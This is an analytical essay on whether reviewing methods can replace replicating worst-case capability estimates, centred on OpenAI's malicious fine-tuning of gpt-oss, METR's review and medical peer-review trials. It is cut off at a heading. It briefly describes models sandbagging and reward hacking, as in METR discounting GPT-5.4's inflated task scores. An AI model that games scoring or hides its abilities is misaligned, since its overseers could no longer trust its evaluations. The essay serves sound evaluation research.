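# Can reviewing methods substitute for independent replication of worst-case capability estimates?

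## Worst-case capability estimates and the ways outsiders can check them

A worst-case capability estimate is an estimate of the highest dangerous capability that a defined attacker could get from an AI model. AI companies make these estimates mainly before they release a model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone can then download, run and alter. The company acts as the attacker by training its own model further, so that the model stops refusing harmful requests and perhaps gets better at biology or hacking, and then measures the result. If the model stays below the capability threshold, the level at which the company's own policy treats a model as dangerous, the company reports that even a determined attacker could not get the model to reach it.

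Few outsiders can check a developer's worst-case capability estimate by repeating the work behind it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says this work takes infrastructure and expertise "not commonly available outside of major AI labs", and gives that as the reason the company asked outside experts to review its methods rather than repeat the experiment before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss. Other developers will face the same difficulty. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes a study in which the company fine-tuned (further trained) its own open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, to find their worst-case capabilities. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, calls for developers to treat such a test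 as a necessary step before an open-weight release.

### What the developer claims, and about which attacker

Suppose a developer picks 100 tasks to represent a dangerous skill and sets its threshold at 60 solved. It trains the model further and gives it tools, and the model solves 41, so the developer concludes that the model falls short of the threshold. Real thresholds are seldom this precise. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, defines its "High" level in words. In biology, a High model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and somebody has to judge what score would meet that definition.

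The claim also depends on which attacker the developer assumes. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's paper on gpt-oss, assumes an attacker who has technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch. Tse and colleagues sort attackers into four tiers: ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and well-resourced actors who can match a developer's own team. OpenAI's attacker falls roughly in the top two. Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model has to be assessed against the top tier, because one capable group can strip the safeguards and republish the altered model for everyone else.

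Developers also differ in how hard they try to reach the worst case. Thinking Machines describes training Inkling to comply with harmful requests. OpenAI did the same with gpt-oss, then trained it to perform better at the dangerous tasks. Both companies refer to the worst case, but an attacker may be able to make a model much more dangerous than it becomes when it only stops refusing.

### Why the result is a lower bound

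Elicitation means getting a model to show all it can do, through training, tools, prompting or repeated attempts. Assume for now that the attacker could do anything the developer did. Let W be the best score the attacker could get by any method available to it, and R the best score the developer got by the methods it tried. The developer tried only some of the possible methods, so R ≤ W. The developer wants to show that W < 60, but its result of R = 41 doesn't establish this. No R below 60 could, because the attacker might reach 60 with a method the developer didn't try. An R of 60 or more would have shown that W is at least 60 and that the model is therefore dangerous.

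Developers themselves accept this point. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that when scores are still rising with more effort, evaluators should call the result "only a lower-bound estimate". Its example comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which let models work longer on simulated computer networks. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising when the models reached the new limit. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) concludes that a developer should publish its score as a lower bound, along with the test conditions. Wallace and colleagues concede that they "might undershoot maximum capability elicitation", and list small training sets and simple tools among the reasons.

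A margin of error does not fix this, because it accounts only for chance in the choice of tasks. If the 100 tasks are a random sample from a larger pool, the usual 95% interval around 41 runs from about 31 to 51. Using a thousand tasks would narrow it to about three points either way but would not change the gap between R and W.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that behavioural tests give no upper bound on a model's capability unless the model cooperates, because a model that has an ability can behave exactly like one that lacks it. Evaluators call deliberate underperformance "sandbagging".

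Even the lower bound holds only if the successes are real. A model may collect points by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, which evaluators call reward hacking, or by finding the answers online. OpenAI cites an evaluation of GPT-5.4 by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR first estimated that the model could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After human reviewers found cases of reward hacking and METR discounted them, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. So the 41 in the example could overstate what the model did and still underestimate what it could do.

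Tse and colleagues nonetheless write that tampering tests, in which the developer alters the model as an attacker would, provide "tighter upper bounds" on worst-case behaviour. This can be right if the attacker cannot do everything the developer did. If the developer's best method beats every method the attacker has, the attacker will score no higher than the developer's 41. Wallace and colleagues reason this way about novices, who could not have assembled some of the training data that OpenAI used. The upper bound then depends on an assumption about who the attackers are and what methods they have, which no score on the 100 tasks can confirm. The assumption also has to stay true for years, since nobody can recall published weights and attackers will have better methods later.

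### Six checks, from the cheapest to the dearest

The outside check that takes the fewest resources is a *methodology review*, in which reviewers judge an experiment's design, evidence and reasoning without running it. They receive documents such as a draft paper, a description of the training data and perhaps some sample records, and they produce recommendations but no new data. Reviewers of the 41 might notice that the extra training contained nothing resembling thirty of the tasks, and ask the developer to add some. They would probably not notice that the scoring program had crashed on six tasks and counted them as failures. According to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, such a review "cannot catch implementation errors or runtime issues" that emerge only in actual testing.

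In a *reanalysis*, outsiders receive the original data, here the score of every attempt at every task, and compute the results again. The Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) distinguishes repeating the same analysis on the same data, which tests reproducibility, from trying other justifiable analyses on it, which tests robustness. Suppose the model tried each task ten times and solved an average of 41 tasks per round. A reanalyst could instead count a task as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeded, which might raise the figure to 55. That count is arguably better if an attacker can retry freely.

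*Reading rollouts* takes more hours. A rollout is the full record of one model attempt at one task, including its reasoning, tool use and replies. Outsiders read these records and judge for themselves what happened, without running the model again. They might find that the model refused seven of the tasks it failed and looked up the answers to four of those it solved, which a table of scores would not show. Developers are reluctant to share such records. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels of disclosure about a company's internal tests. The lowest level is bare assertions about the tests, the next is descriptions of the method, and only the highest includes transcripts and the full internal reports.

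In a *partial rerun*, outsiders repeat one affordable part of the experiment. They typically get access to the tasks and the model that the developer has already fine-tuned, and they produce new scores without any new training. Outsiders whose own scoring program did not crash might get 45 and look for the reason. Public weights alone do not make this possible. OpenAI released gpt-oss but withheld the versions it had trained for harm. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, and the second level includes repeating a sample of internal tests. It roughly estimates that an entire audit would cost $1 million or more at that level, compared with $300,000 to $600,000 at the first.

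A *full replication* repeats everything, including training. Outsiders need the original model, the training data, the recipe and the machines, and they produce a newly trained model with its own scores. If the developer's training run departed from its written recipe, for instance through a wrong setting, the discrepancy should appear here. If the developer followed the recipe but the recipe was weak, a faithful replication will score near 41 again. The Frontier Model Forum adds that exact repetition may be infeasible where it would expose trade secrets, and that models vary from run to run anyway.

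In an *independent attempt*, outsiders use their own methods to find out how capable the model can be made. They receive the model, or permission to fine-tune it on the developer's systems, and produce data that the developer never had. If they reach 63, the developer's conclusion is wrong, however well it ran its own experiment, but if they reach 35, they have shown mainly that their attempt was weaker. How this check ranks in cost against the others is debatable. A small team with a better harness (the software that gives a model its tools and memory) may spend very little, but an attempt strong enough that failing to beat the developer's score would be informative could easily cost more than the original experiment.

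### Where the industry puts methodology review

The Frontier Model Forum divides outside assessments by function. Confirmation means examining the developer's own work through replication testing, methodology review or holistic review. Robustness means bringing different methods, either in open-ended assessment or in adversarial testing, where outsiders attack the safeguards. Supplementation means lending the developer expertise or extra staff. In a holistic review, outsiders follow the reasoning from test results to the safety conclusion and look for mistakes such as taking absence of evidence for evidence of absence. Reading 41 as a ceiling is that mistake, and a careful reader can catch it without running any tests.

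OpenAI's 2025 post lists three forms of outside assessment: independent evaluations, in which outside teams apply their own methods; methodology reviews; and probing by subject-matter experts, who try the model on realistic tasks from their field and score the help it gives. The two schemes only partly match the six checks.

| Check | Frontier Model Forum | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Methodology review | Confirmation: methodology review, holistic review | Methodology review |
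| Reanalysis | No separate category | No separate category |
| Reading rollouts | No separate category | Part of the methodology review of gpt-oss |
| Partial rerun | Confirmation: replication testing | No category |
| Full replication | No category that includes retraining | No category |
| Independent attempt | Robustness: open-ended assessment, adversarial testing | Independent evaluations; expert probing in part |

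Two of the terms are easy to misread. The forum uses "replication testing" to mean running the developer's evaluations again, which for a worst-case estimate is only a partial rerun because it leaves out the costly training. The forum's "robustness" requires new tests, whereas the Center for Open Science uses the same word for new analyses of old data.

The larger gap is in OpenAI's list, which includes no form of assessment that repeats the company's own experiment. OpenAI defends the choice for gpt-oss on grounds of feasibility and adds that outside evaluations probably would not have given direct insight into the worst case. Both points may be correct, but they only explain why a review was the available check, not how well the review substituted for a replication.

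### Substitute for what, and against which errors?

Review is better than replication for improving an experiment, because reviewers can comment while the developer can still change the design. The Frontier Model Forum considers reviews most valuable at that stage. Checking whether the developer really obtained 41 requires another method, since a reviewer who works from the developer's documents has to take most of that on trust. Even a perfect replication would not show whether any attacker could reach 60, because it would only confirm R. Only an independent attempt produces new evidence that W is higher.

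The score of 41 may mislead because the tasks measure the wrong skill, because software failed, because of chance, or because the developer selected convenient runs or did not try hard enough. Honest mistakes and deceit call for different checks. Brundage and colleagues expect audits at their two lower levels to catch some errors but to be much less likely to catch intentional deception.

Whether a review can substitute for a replication therefore depends on the decision being made, such as whether to release a model's weights, and on the particular error that would reverse it. The comparison requires estimating how likely a review is to reveal that error, how likely a replication or an independent attempt is to reveal it, and whether the difference is large enough to change the decision.

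## How OpenAI's gpt-oss estimate was made and reviewed

OpenAI released gpt-oss on August 5, 2025, in two sizes, with about 117 billion and 21 billion weights. Wallace and colleagues ran their worst-case study on the larger model, which they call gpt-oss. They named their method *malicious fine-tuning*, or MFT, and applied it to biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also tracks AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research, but Wallace and colleagues judged gpt-oss far from the High level in that category and doubted that some extra training would change that.

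### Training the model for harm

To simulate a well-funded attacker, Wallace and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. They used the same system that OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models.

In part of the training, OpenAI rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none, and its score on a general science test held up. Removing refusals makes the model more dangerous, but it also lets evaluators measure what the model knows. The released gpt-oss scores zero on a set of questions about creating biological threats because it refuses to answer, so that score doesn't measure its knowledge.

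The rest of the training aimed to raise the model's ability. For biology, OpenAI trained it to search the web while it reasoned. The training data combined public question sets, OpenAI's own private question sets, and laboratory protocols (step-by-step instructions for experiments) into which another OpenAI model, o3, had inserted mistakes. For cybersecurity, OpenAI used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a program or system to find a hidden string of text. The model had a command line and a web browser. Many solutions are online, so OpenAI blocked the sites that carried them, and it reports seeing no cheating.

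The specialised training seems to have added less than one might expect. In biology, Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to removing refusals and to the browser. In cybersecurity, the original model never refused, and the browser hardly helped. The trained model made no attempt to browse 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time.

The gains may have been small because OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss so extensively that little ability remained to draw out, which is roughly what Wallace and colleagues expected. Or their data may have been too limited. The cybersecurity set, for example, covered cryptography well but contained no real, previously unknown software flaws. The small gains fit both explanations, but an attacker with better data would get larger gains only if the second is right.

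Wallace and colleagues also did not test whether an attacker could make gpt-oss more capable by training it on the kind of biology text OpenAI had removed. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved several other biology datasets. As an indirect check, they compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained without these cuts. After the same anti-refusal training, the two models scored about the same on biology. Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker might therefore gain little quickly by restoring the biology text, but they still list such training among the ways they may have underestimated the worst case.

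### Where the model fell short in biology

Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with human experts and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already placed below High. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Some of the expert figures come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the technical document released with the models.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss | o3 | Human experts |
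|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about biological threats | 72 | 72 | about 20 |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, multiple choice | 76 or 77 | 76 or 77 | 80 (consensus), 63 (80th percentile) |
| ProtocolQA | 28 | 39 | 54 (high baseline), 42 (median) |
| TroubleshootingBench | 26 | 32 | 36 (80th percentile) |

The fine-tuned model knew a great deal but was poor at working out why an experiment had failed. In ProtocolQA, a model is given a published protocol that contains a mistake, along with a description of the bad result, and has to find the fix. TroubleshootingBench uses the same task with protocols that scientists wrote from their own laboratory work and that are not available online.

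OpenAI's two documents differ on whether gpt-oss or o3 scores higher on tacit knowledge, the kind people usually learn by working in a lab, but the gap is only about a point, which is well within the noise. Wallace and colleagues report that gpt-oss scored a point higher, while OpenAI's model card names o3 as the best performer. The results may differ because the paper's were for a near-final version of gpt-oss and the model card's were for the released one.

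It matters more which experts the model has to beat. The consensus score of 80 comes from giving the answer most experts chose on every question. The 63 is the score of a single expert who did better than about 80% of the others. So the fine-tuned model beats a very good individual expert on this test but falls short of the consensus. The ProtocolQA baseline of 54 is labeled inconsistently, as the 80th percentile of experts in the paper and as the expert consensus in the model card.

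Of the two troubleshooting tests, ProtocolQA is the better evidence that the model falls short of experts. It has 108 questions, so chance in the choice of questions could move the model's score of 28 by up to about 8 points either way, which would still leave it below even the median expert. OpenAI scored TroubleshootingBench on 52 questions, so the model's score of 26 could move by up to about 12 points, enough to reach the expert figure of 36. The experts answered the same 52 questions, which makes the comparison firmer than this range implies, but it is still weaker evidence than the ProtocolQA result.

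### Where it fell short in cybersecurity

Malicious fine-tuning slightly raised the score on professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, but Wallace and colleagues could not distinguish the increase from chance. According to OpenAI, the fine-tuned model scored 3 percentage points below o3. Both documents count a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds.

They also used five cyber ranges, small emulated networks in which the model has to carry out a complete attack. Every model scored 0% without hints. The paper suggests that hints produced some successes, but the model card states that no model solved any scenario even with them. Since o3 also scored zero, the ranges cannot show whether gpt-oss is better or worse than o3. They do support the claim that these models could not run such operations alone, at least with the tools OpenAI gave them.

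The model's failures partly support that qualification. It misjudged time limits, misused its tools, and gave up too early on promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues think these failures reflect weak general ability, which a little training on security puzzles would not fix. But they also cite research in which a better harness improved performance by tracking progress and dividing tasks among several copies of the model. An attacker might therefore fix some of these failures without changing the weights.

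OpenAI tried three more methods to see whether it had missed an easy gain. It trained gpt-oss on successful attempts by a stronger internal model, let it generate several possible next steps and choose among them, and let it retry whole challenges. OpenAI reports that none of these added more than four percentage points or would have brought gpt-oss up to o3's level. For biology, it also had several copies of the model vote on each multiple-choice answer, which did not help.

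Retrying deserves a closer look. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model tends to repeat its own mistakes, however, so extra attempts are worth less than this. Wallace and colleagues allowed for that by replacing k with k^α:

pass@k = 100 · (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

With α below 1, the percentage of challenges solved rises towards 100 more slowly. They fitted this curve to the professional challenges and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of them. The "four points" can therefore describe only a modest number of retries. They think hundreds of attempts may be practical for a well-resourced attacker working offline, for example by searching open-source code for flaws, but would deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. For the offline attacker, the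 score after 12 attempts could be far below the worst case even without better training.

### How much depends on o3

OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss stays below High relies heavily on a comparison with o3. Fine-tuned gpt-oss was no better than o3 overall, and OpenAI had already classified o3 as below High. This argument doesn't require OpenAI to say what score would count as High, but it is only as reliable as the classification of o3.

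METR (2025), in its account of reviewing the study, describes o3 as close to the High threshold in biology and reports that it had beaten expert baselines on three of four biology tests, the exception being ProtocolQA. For tacit knowledge, this appears to use the lower baseline of 63. By July 2025 OpenAI was treating another model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. A fault in ProtocolQA could therefore have put o3 on the wrong side of the threshold, and gpt-oss with it.

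Wallace and colleagues also argue that releasing gpt-oss would add little to what attackers could already download. They compared it with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and found that on most biology tests at least one of them scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. They did not maliciously fine-tune these competitors. Fine-tuned versions would presumably have scored higher and made gpt-oss look less exceptional, so the raw comparison understates the strength of the argument.

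On TroubleshootingBench, gpt-oss beat the other open models by a statistically significant margin even before malicious fine-tuning, which weakens the argument that its release adds little risk. Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could bring open models to a dangerous level. In their abstract for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, they conclude that the "net new harm" from the release is limited, a relative claim that can be true even of a model whose absolute danger is close to the threshold.

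### What the reviewers received and could recommend

OpenAI asked for reviews from METR, SecureBio (a nonprofit that studies risks from biotechnology), and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. METR published the fullest account on October 23, 2025, eleven weeks after the model's release. Its nondisclosure agreement gave OpenAI the right to review and approve that account.

According to METR, OpenAI's guidelines required each recommendation to improve elicitation or add tests, to concern catastrophic risk, and to be feasible for OpenAI within 14 business days using data it could obtain. These limits made OpenAI likely to act on the advice, but they also excluded anything slow. A trial in which novices attempt laboratory work with the model's help would come much closer to OpenAI's definition of High than any multiple-choice test, but nobody could design and run one in that time.

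METR did not assess the model's capabilities as a whole or the merits of releasing it. OpenAI also did not ask METR about attackers with more resources than the one in the paper. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights for others to build on. Because anyone can alter and republish the model, the worst case could plausibly exceed OpenAI's estimate in this way.

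The reviewers initially received an early draft of the paper with preliminary results from o4-mini, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and rollouts from tests of o4-mini after malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI says it also held a one-hour question session with the paper's authors. OpenAI then ran the gpt-oss experiments in light of the reviewers' recommendations, and METR judged the outcome from the published paper and OpenAI's explanations.

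Much of the review's value came from its timing, because the reviewers could change the experiment before it produced its results. But the rollouts they had read came from o4-mini, not gpt-oss. Reading them helped the reviewers check whether the method worked in general, whether refusals persisted, and whether the model used its tools sensibly. It would not have revealed a later problem in the gpt-oss runs, such as a scoring program failing in August.

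### What OpenAI did about the urgent requests

METR submitted 17 recommendations. Seven concerned elicitation, six were requests for more tests, three were requests for other information, and one was a proposed mitigation, a type of recommendation that an earlier version of the guidelines had allowed. METR marked six as urgent and considers five of those implemented and the sixth partially addressed.

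Two of the urgent recommendations concerned the experiment itself. METR asked OpenAI to fine-tune on biology data that looked more like ProtocolQA, and OpenAI added the protocols with deliberate mistakes. This was probably the review's most valuable change to the estimate, because it added training on the skill that kept the model below the experts. When the fine-tuned model still scored only 28 on ProtocolQA, lack of practice became a less plausible explanation. Wallace and colleagues write that their own early experiments had suggested the same weakness, so OpenAI might have added such data without the advice. METR also asked for extra checks on ProtocolQA, which uncovered or confirmed a fault in the test.

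Three more requests improved the reporting:

- METR wanted to know how scores changed as the model spent more computing time on each problem, in both biology and cybersecurity. It credits OpenAI with providing such plots for one test. The paper also contains plots of this kind for capture-the-flag challenges.
- It asked OpenAI to state what computing power, expertise and data it assumed for "low-resource" attackers. OpenAI responded with the attacker who has a seven-figure budget, who is low on resources only when compared with a company that can train such a model from scratch.
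- It asked for refusal rates before and after the fine-tuning, and for a count of failures caused by refusal as opposed to inability. OpenAI added separate results for the version of gpt-oss that it had trained only to stop refusing.

The last urgent item, a request for clear criteria for calling a model High, went largely unmet.

OpenAI also turned down three recommendations that reviewers had marked as urgent. None of them matches METR's six, so they presumably came from SecureBio or Kang. The first was to let the model generate several answers and pick the best on every test. OpenAI declined because it expected little gain from full reruns. This may be right, but some of the published scores therefore come from less elicitation than a reviewer considered necessary. The second was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI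 kept it as a safety signal that no other test provided. Without ProtocolQA, the case that o3 was below High in biology would have depended on tests that o3 had already passed at expert level and on the new TroubleshootingBench. The third was to compare refusals in open and closed models, which OpenAI thought would reveal little.

### The fault in ProtocolQA

METR reports that the request for extra checks led to the discovery that "an earlier version of ProtocolQA overestimated performance". OpenAI fixed the problems and reran all models on the new version. This is the clearest case in the episode of someone finding an error in a number.

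Neither METR nor OpenAI has described the fault or given the size of the overestimate. One clue is in the model card, where OpenAI says it reran o3 on ProtocolQA with a blocklist "to ensure consistency". A blocklist prevents a model with a browser from reading certain websites, so o3 may have been able to look up the original protocols in earlier runs. This is only a guess, and the fault may have been in the questions or in the grading, which another AI model did.

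It is also unclear who deserves the credit. METR recommended robustness checks, perhaps because its reviewers had spotted something suspicious in the o4-mini rollouts, or because they wanted extra care with the one test that seemed to determine the classification. In either case, the reviewers showed OpenAI where to look, but OpenAI needed new runs to get the right numbers because documents alone would not have supplied them.

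Correcting the fault lowered the scores, which made the models look safer. It probably did not change the classification of o3, which by METR's account was already below the expert baseline on ProtocolQA. A fault that made scores too low would be more worrying, because it could have hidden a High model, and OpenAI's staff would have had less reason to suspect a score that matched their expectations. The check that METR requested could have caught that kind of fault too.

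OpenAI also built TroubleshootingBench from protocols that are not online, so a model could not have memorised the answers in training or found them with a browser. Both o3 and gpt-oss scored below the experts on this test too, which makes it less likely that their low ProtocolQA scores were an artefact. But OpenAI itself designed the test, recruited the 12 experts for the baseline and scored the models.

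### Eight recommendations or nine

METR states that OpenAI claimed in the model card to have incorporated 9 of METR's 17 recommendations. METR's own table shows 8 incorporated: five on elicitation, two on additional tests and one of the requests for information.

The model card does not contain the figure "9 of 17". In it, OpenAI writes that the reviewers submitted 22 recommendations in total and that it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked as urgent. There are two possible explanations for the figure, both guesses. METR may have mistaken this 9 for a count of its own recommendations. Or OpenAI may have told METR that it had adopted 9, counting the 8 that METR lists as implemented plus the request for clear criteria, which the model card's appendix lists as implemented but METR does not.

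The totals conflict in another way. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, the other two reviewers made 5. But if 6 of the 12 urgent recommendations were METR's, the other 6 must have come from those two reviewers, which is one more than they made. OpenAI may have merged overlapping recommendations or sorted them differently. METR's account details only its six urgent recommendations, and the model card doesn't list which reviewer made each one. A public list of all the recommendations, with the reviewer, urgency and OpenAI's decision for each, would resolve the discrepancy.

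None of this affects the scores, but readers should be careful about using a count such as "OpenAI adopted 9 of 17 recommendations" to measure how well the review worked. The count depends on who decides what qualifies as adopted, and it gives a new plot the same weight as a change in the training data.

### The criteria that OpenAI did not disclose

METR asked what would make OpenAI classify a model as High, for example which expert baselines the model would have to exceed, and why ProtocolQA was among the tests. OpenAI answered that it based the classification on "a holistic process" that takes in test results, threat models, safeguards and other evidence. It said it included ProtocolQA to measure the ability to detect errors, which the other tests could not measure.

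When METR raised the matter again after the paper came out, OpenAI replied that it did have "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. Pre-registration means fixing the criterion before seeing the result, so that nobody can change it afterwards. According to METR, OpenAI did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them, or how it had registered them. Pre-registration gives outsiders little protection if they cannot see what a company registered or when.

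People can agree on all the published scores and still disagree about whether the model is High. For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI does name an "indicative threshold" of 36.4%, the 80th percentile of experts. If the same standard applied to tacit knowledge, fine-tuned gpt-oss would exceed it, scoring about 76 against a threshold of 63. If the standard there is the consensus score of 80, the model is still below it. If a model must exceed the experts on every test to count as High, the two troubleshooting tests alone rule that out for gpt-oss. A rule that required a model to exceed them on only most tests might have given a different answer.

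There is a reasonable case for OpenAI's approach, because OpenAI defines High in biology by how much a model helps novices, and no benchmark measures that directly. A rigid cut-off could lead OpenAI to classify a model as High because it is good at quizzes, or to miss a danger that the tests do not cover. METR accepts that fixed thresholds are awkward when a developer adds new tests, and proposes that developers regularly update their concrete thresholds and share them with the public or with reviewers before running the evaluations. That would leave room for judgement while still letting outsiders see whether the company had later changed its thresholds. OpenAI would not have had to reveal anything about dangerous biology except which scores it found worrying.

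OpenAI also did not ask METR to judge whether the justification for the thresholds was valid, only whether it was clear. In the example of a model that solves 41 tasks against a threshold of 60, METR could read about the 41 and suggest ways to raise it, but OpenAI did not disclose the 60. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group, which had received the reviewers' recommendations, made the final decision. It looked at the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High. METR did not say in its account whether it agreed with that conclusion.

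METR's discussion of the threshold criteria originally described differences between the early draft and the published paper. OpenAI asked METR to remove that description, saying that the content of drafts is confidential, and METR did. METR discloses the removal, calls it the one material edit to the content, and states that its conclusions did not change. The public therefore knows that the two versions differed in some way that METR thought relevant to the criteria, but not how. OpenAI may have dropped a criterion that was in the draft, or it may only have reworded an explanation. A dropped criterion would be important evidence about whether the threshold had changed, which was the point on which METR was least satisfied.

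### What SecureBio's tests added

SecureBio took part in the review and also tested the fine-tuned model. Wallace and colleagues write that they and SecureBio "together" ran four sets of automated tests, on work with dangerous pathogens, molecular biology methods, virology troubleshooting, and rare specialist knowledge. On average across the four, fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. OpenAI reports that SecureBio also set longer design tasks and tested the model by hand, and that it found gpt-oss generally ahead of DeepSeek's model but behind o3 in "overall reliability and depth".

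These tests reduce the worry that OpenAI chose tasks that suited its conclusion. They rank the models in broadly the same order, but gpt-oss trails o3 by less than it did on OpenAI's own troubleshooting tests, where the gaps were 6 and 11 points. The smaller gap is slightly less reassuring, given how close o3 was to the threshold. SecureBio worked with the model that OpenAI had already fine-tuned, so its tests don't show what a different training method would have achieved.

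SecureBio's results also lend less support to OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the frontier than a quick reading of the model card suggests. SecureBio compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, the strongest open model available to it, and gpt-oss performed better. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking appeared only after SecureBio had finished, and OpenAI tested these newer models itself before reaching its conclusion. That conclusion may well be right, but SecureBio's results alone pointed to a modest advance over R1-0528.

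The public knows SecureBio's findings on gpt-oss through OpenAI's paper and model card. The arrangement for a later model was more independent. In its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio publishes its own results and states that it kept control of its methods, while OpenAI suggested ways to get the most out of the model.

### How outsiders received the estimate

Commentators mostly approved of the process but were less sure of the conclusion. *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, by thezvi, quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who praised the company for doing the fine-tuning, getting useful outside feedback, and disclosing which recommendations it had rejected. The same post reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, was mostly satisfied with the biology tests. Greenblatt still saw about a 25% chance that people would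 in hindsight regard gpt-oss as having met OpenAI's definition of High.

In August 2025 the study had few precedents. thezvi wrote that when Meta or DeepSeek released open weights, they showed no sign of considering what malicious fine-tuning could do, and at best ran a quick test of the model as released. Thinking Machines has since followed part of OpenAI's example with its Inkling models.

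## How often people who review methods find errors or foresee results

METR's request for extra checks on ProtocolQA led OpenAI to a fault. One success is not enough to estimate how often reviewers succeed, because nobody knows which faults the gpt-oss reviewers missed. To measure a reviewer's accuracy, an experimenter has to know in advance what is wrong with the study. Medical journals have run such experiments since the 1990s, deliberately putting errors into manuscripts and counting how many their reviewers report.

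### Manuscripts with planted flaws

Fiona Godlee, Catharine Gale and Christopher Martyn described a trial of peer reviewers in the Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts* (1997). They took a paper that a weekly medical journal had accepted, wrote eight weaknesses into it with the authors' permission, and sent it to 420 potential reviewers. Among the 221 who replied, the median reviewer commented on two of the weaknesses, and nobody commented on more than five. Neither knowing who had written the paper nor having to sign the report detectably changed how many weaknesses reviewers commented on. In the published version of the trial, the group averages range only from 1.7 to 2.1.

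A larger trial at the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, had much the same result. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), 607 reviewers received three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. Of the nine major errors, the reviewers found an average of 2.58 in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%. They were best at spotting biased randomisation, a way of assigning patients to treatments that can make the groups differ from the start. Errors about the context of the study were among those they most often missed.

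For *Who reviews the reviewers?* (1998), William Baxt, Joseph Waeckerle and colleagues sent a fictitious manuscript to the reviewers of an emergency medicine journal, and most failed to notice that the results did not support the conclusions. A developer who treated a score of 41 as a ceiling would also be drawing a conclusion that the results did not support, and the trial suggests that many reviewers would miss it.

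These counts may understate what reviewers notice. In a letter in Times Higher Education, a reviewer from a *BMJ* experiment with eight planted errors described listing three fatal flaws, judging that the paper would probably never be publishable, and offering to look more closely if the editors wanted a fuller account. This reviewer scores three out of eight when only errors are counted. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) acknowledge in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, their earlier report on the *BMJ* trial, that some reviewers may have stopped once they had found enough to condemn a paper. The reviewers were also unpaid and knew that the papers were part of a study.

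Neither objection explains the whole shortfall. Reviewers who stopped early because they had condemned the paper would mostly have recommended rejection, yet those who did not recommend it found even fewer errors. Over 60% of the rejecting reviewers identified the biased randomisation, compared with under 40% of the others. As for artificial conditions, one of Godlee's groups did not know it was taking part in an experiment, and it did no better. The *BMJ* figures may even overstate how many errors reviewers in general find. Only about half of those whom the journal considered agreed to take part, and those who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors in it than those who stayed.

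Reviewers did much better on the overall verdict. On the second *BMJ* paper, the untrained group found an average of 2.13 of the nine major errors, yet 76% of them recommended rejection, which Schroter and colleagues considered the right answer. One serious flaw is enough to reject a paper, so a reviewer can miss most of the nine and still reach the right verdict. Suppose a reviewer has a 30% chance of noticing each flaw, independently of the others. The reviewer will then find at least one of nine flaws 96% of the time (1 − 0.7⁹), but if the paper has only one flaw, the chance is 30%. A single flaw in otherwise careful work, such as a training set that leaves out the decisive skill, could easily make a worst-case estimate wrong, and the 30% figure is the better guide to that case.

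### Errors that anyone could check

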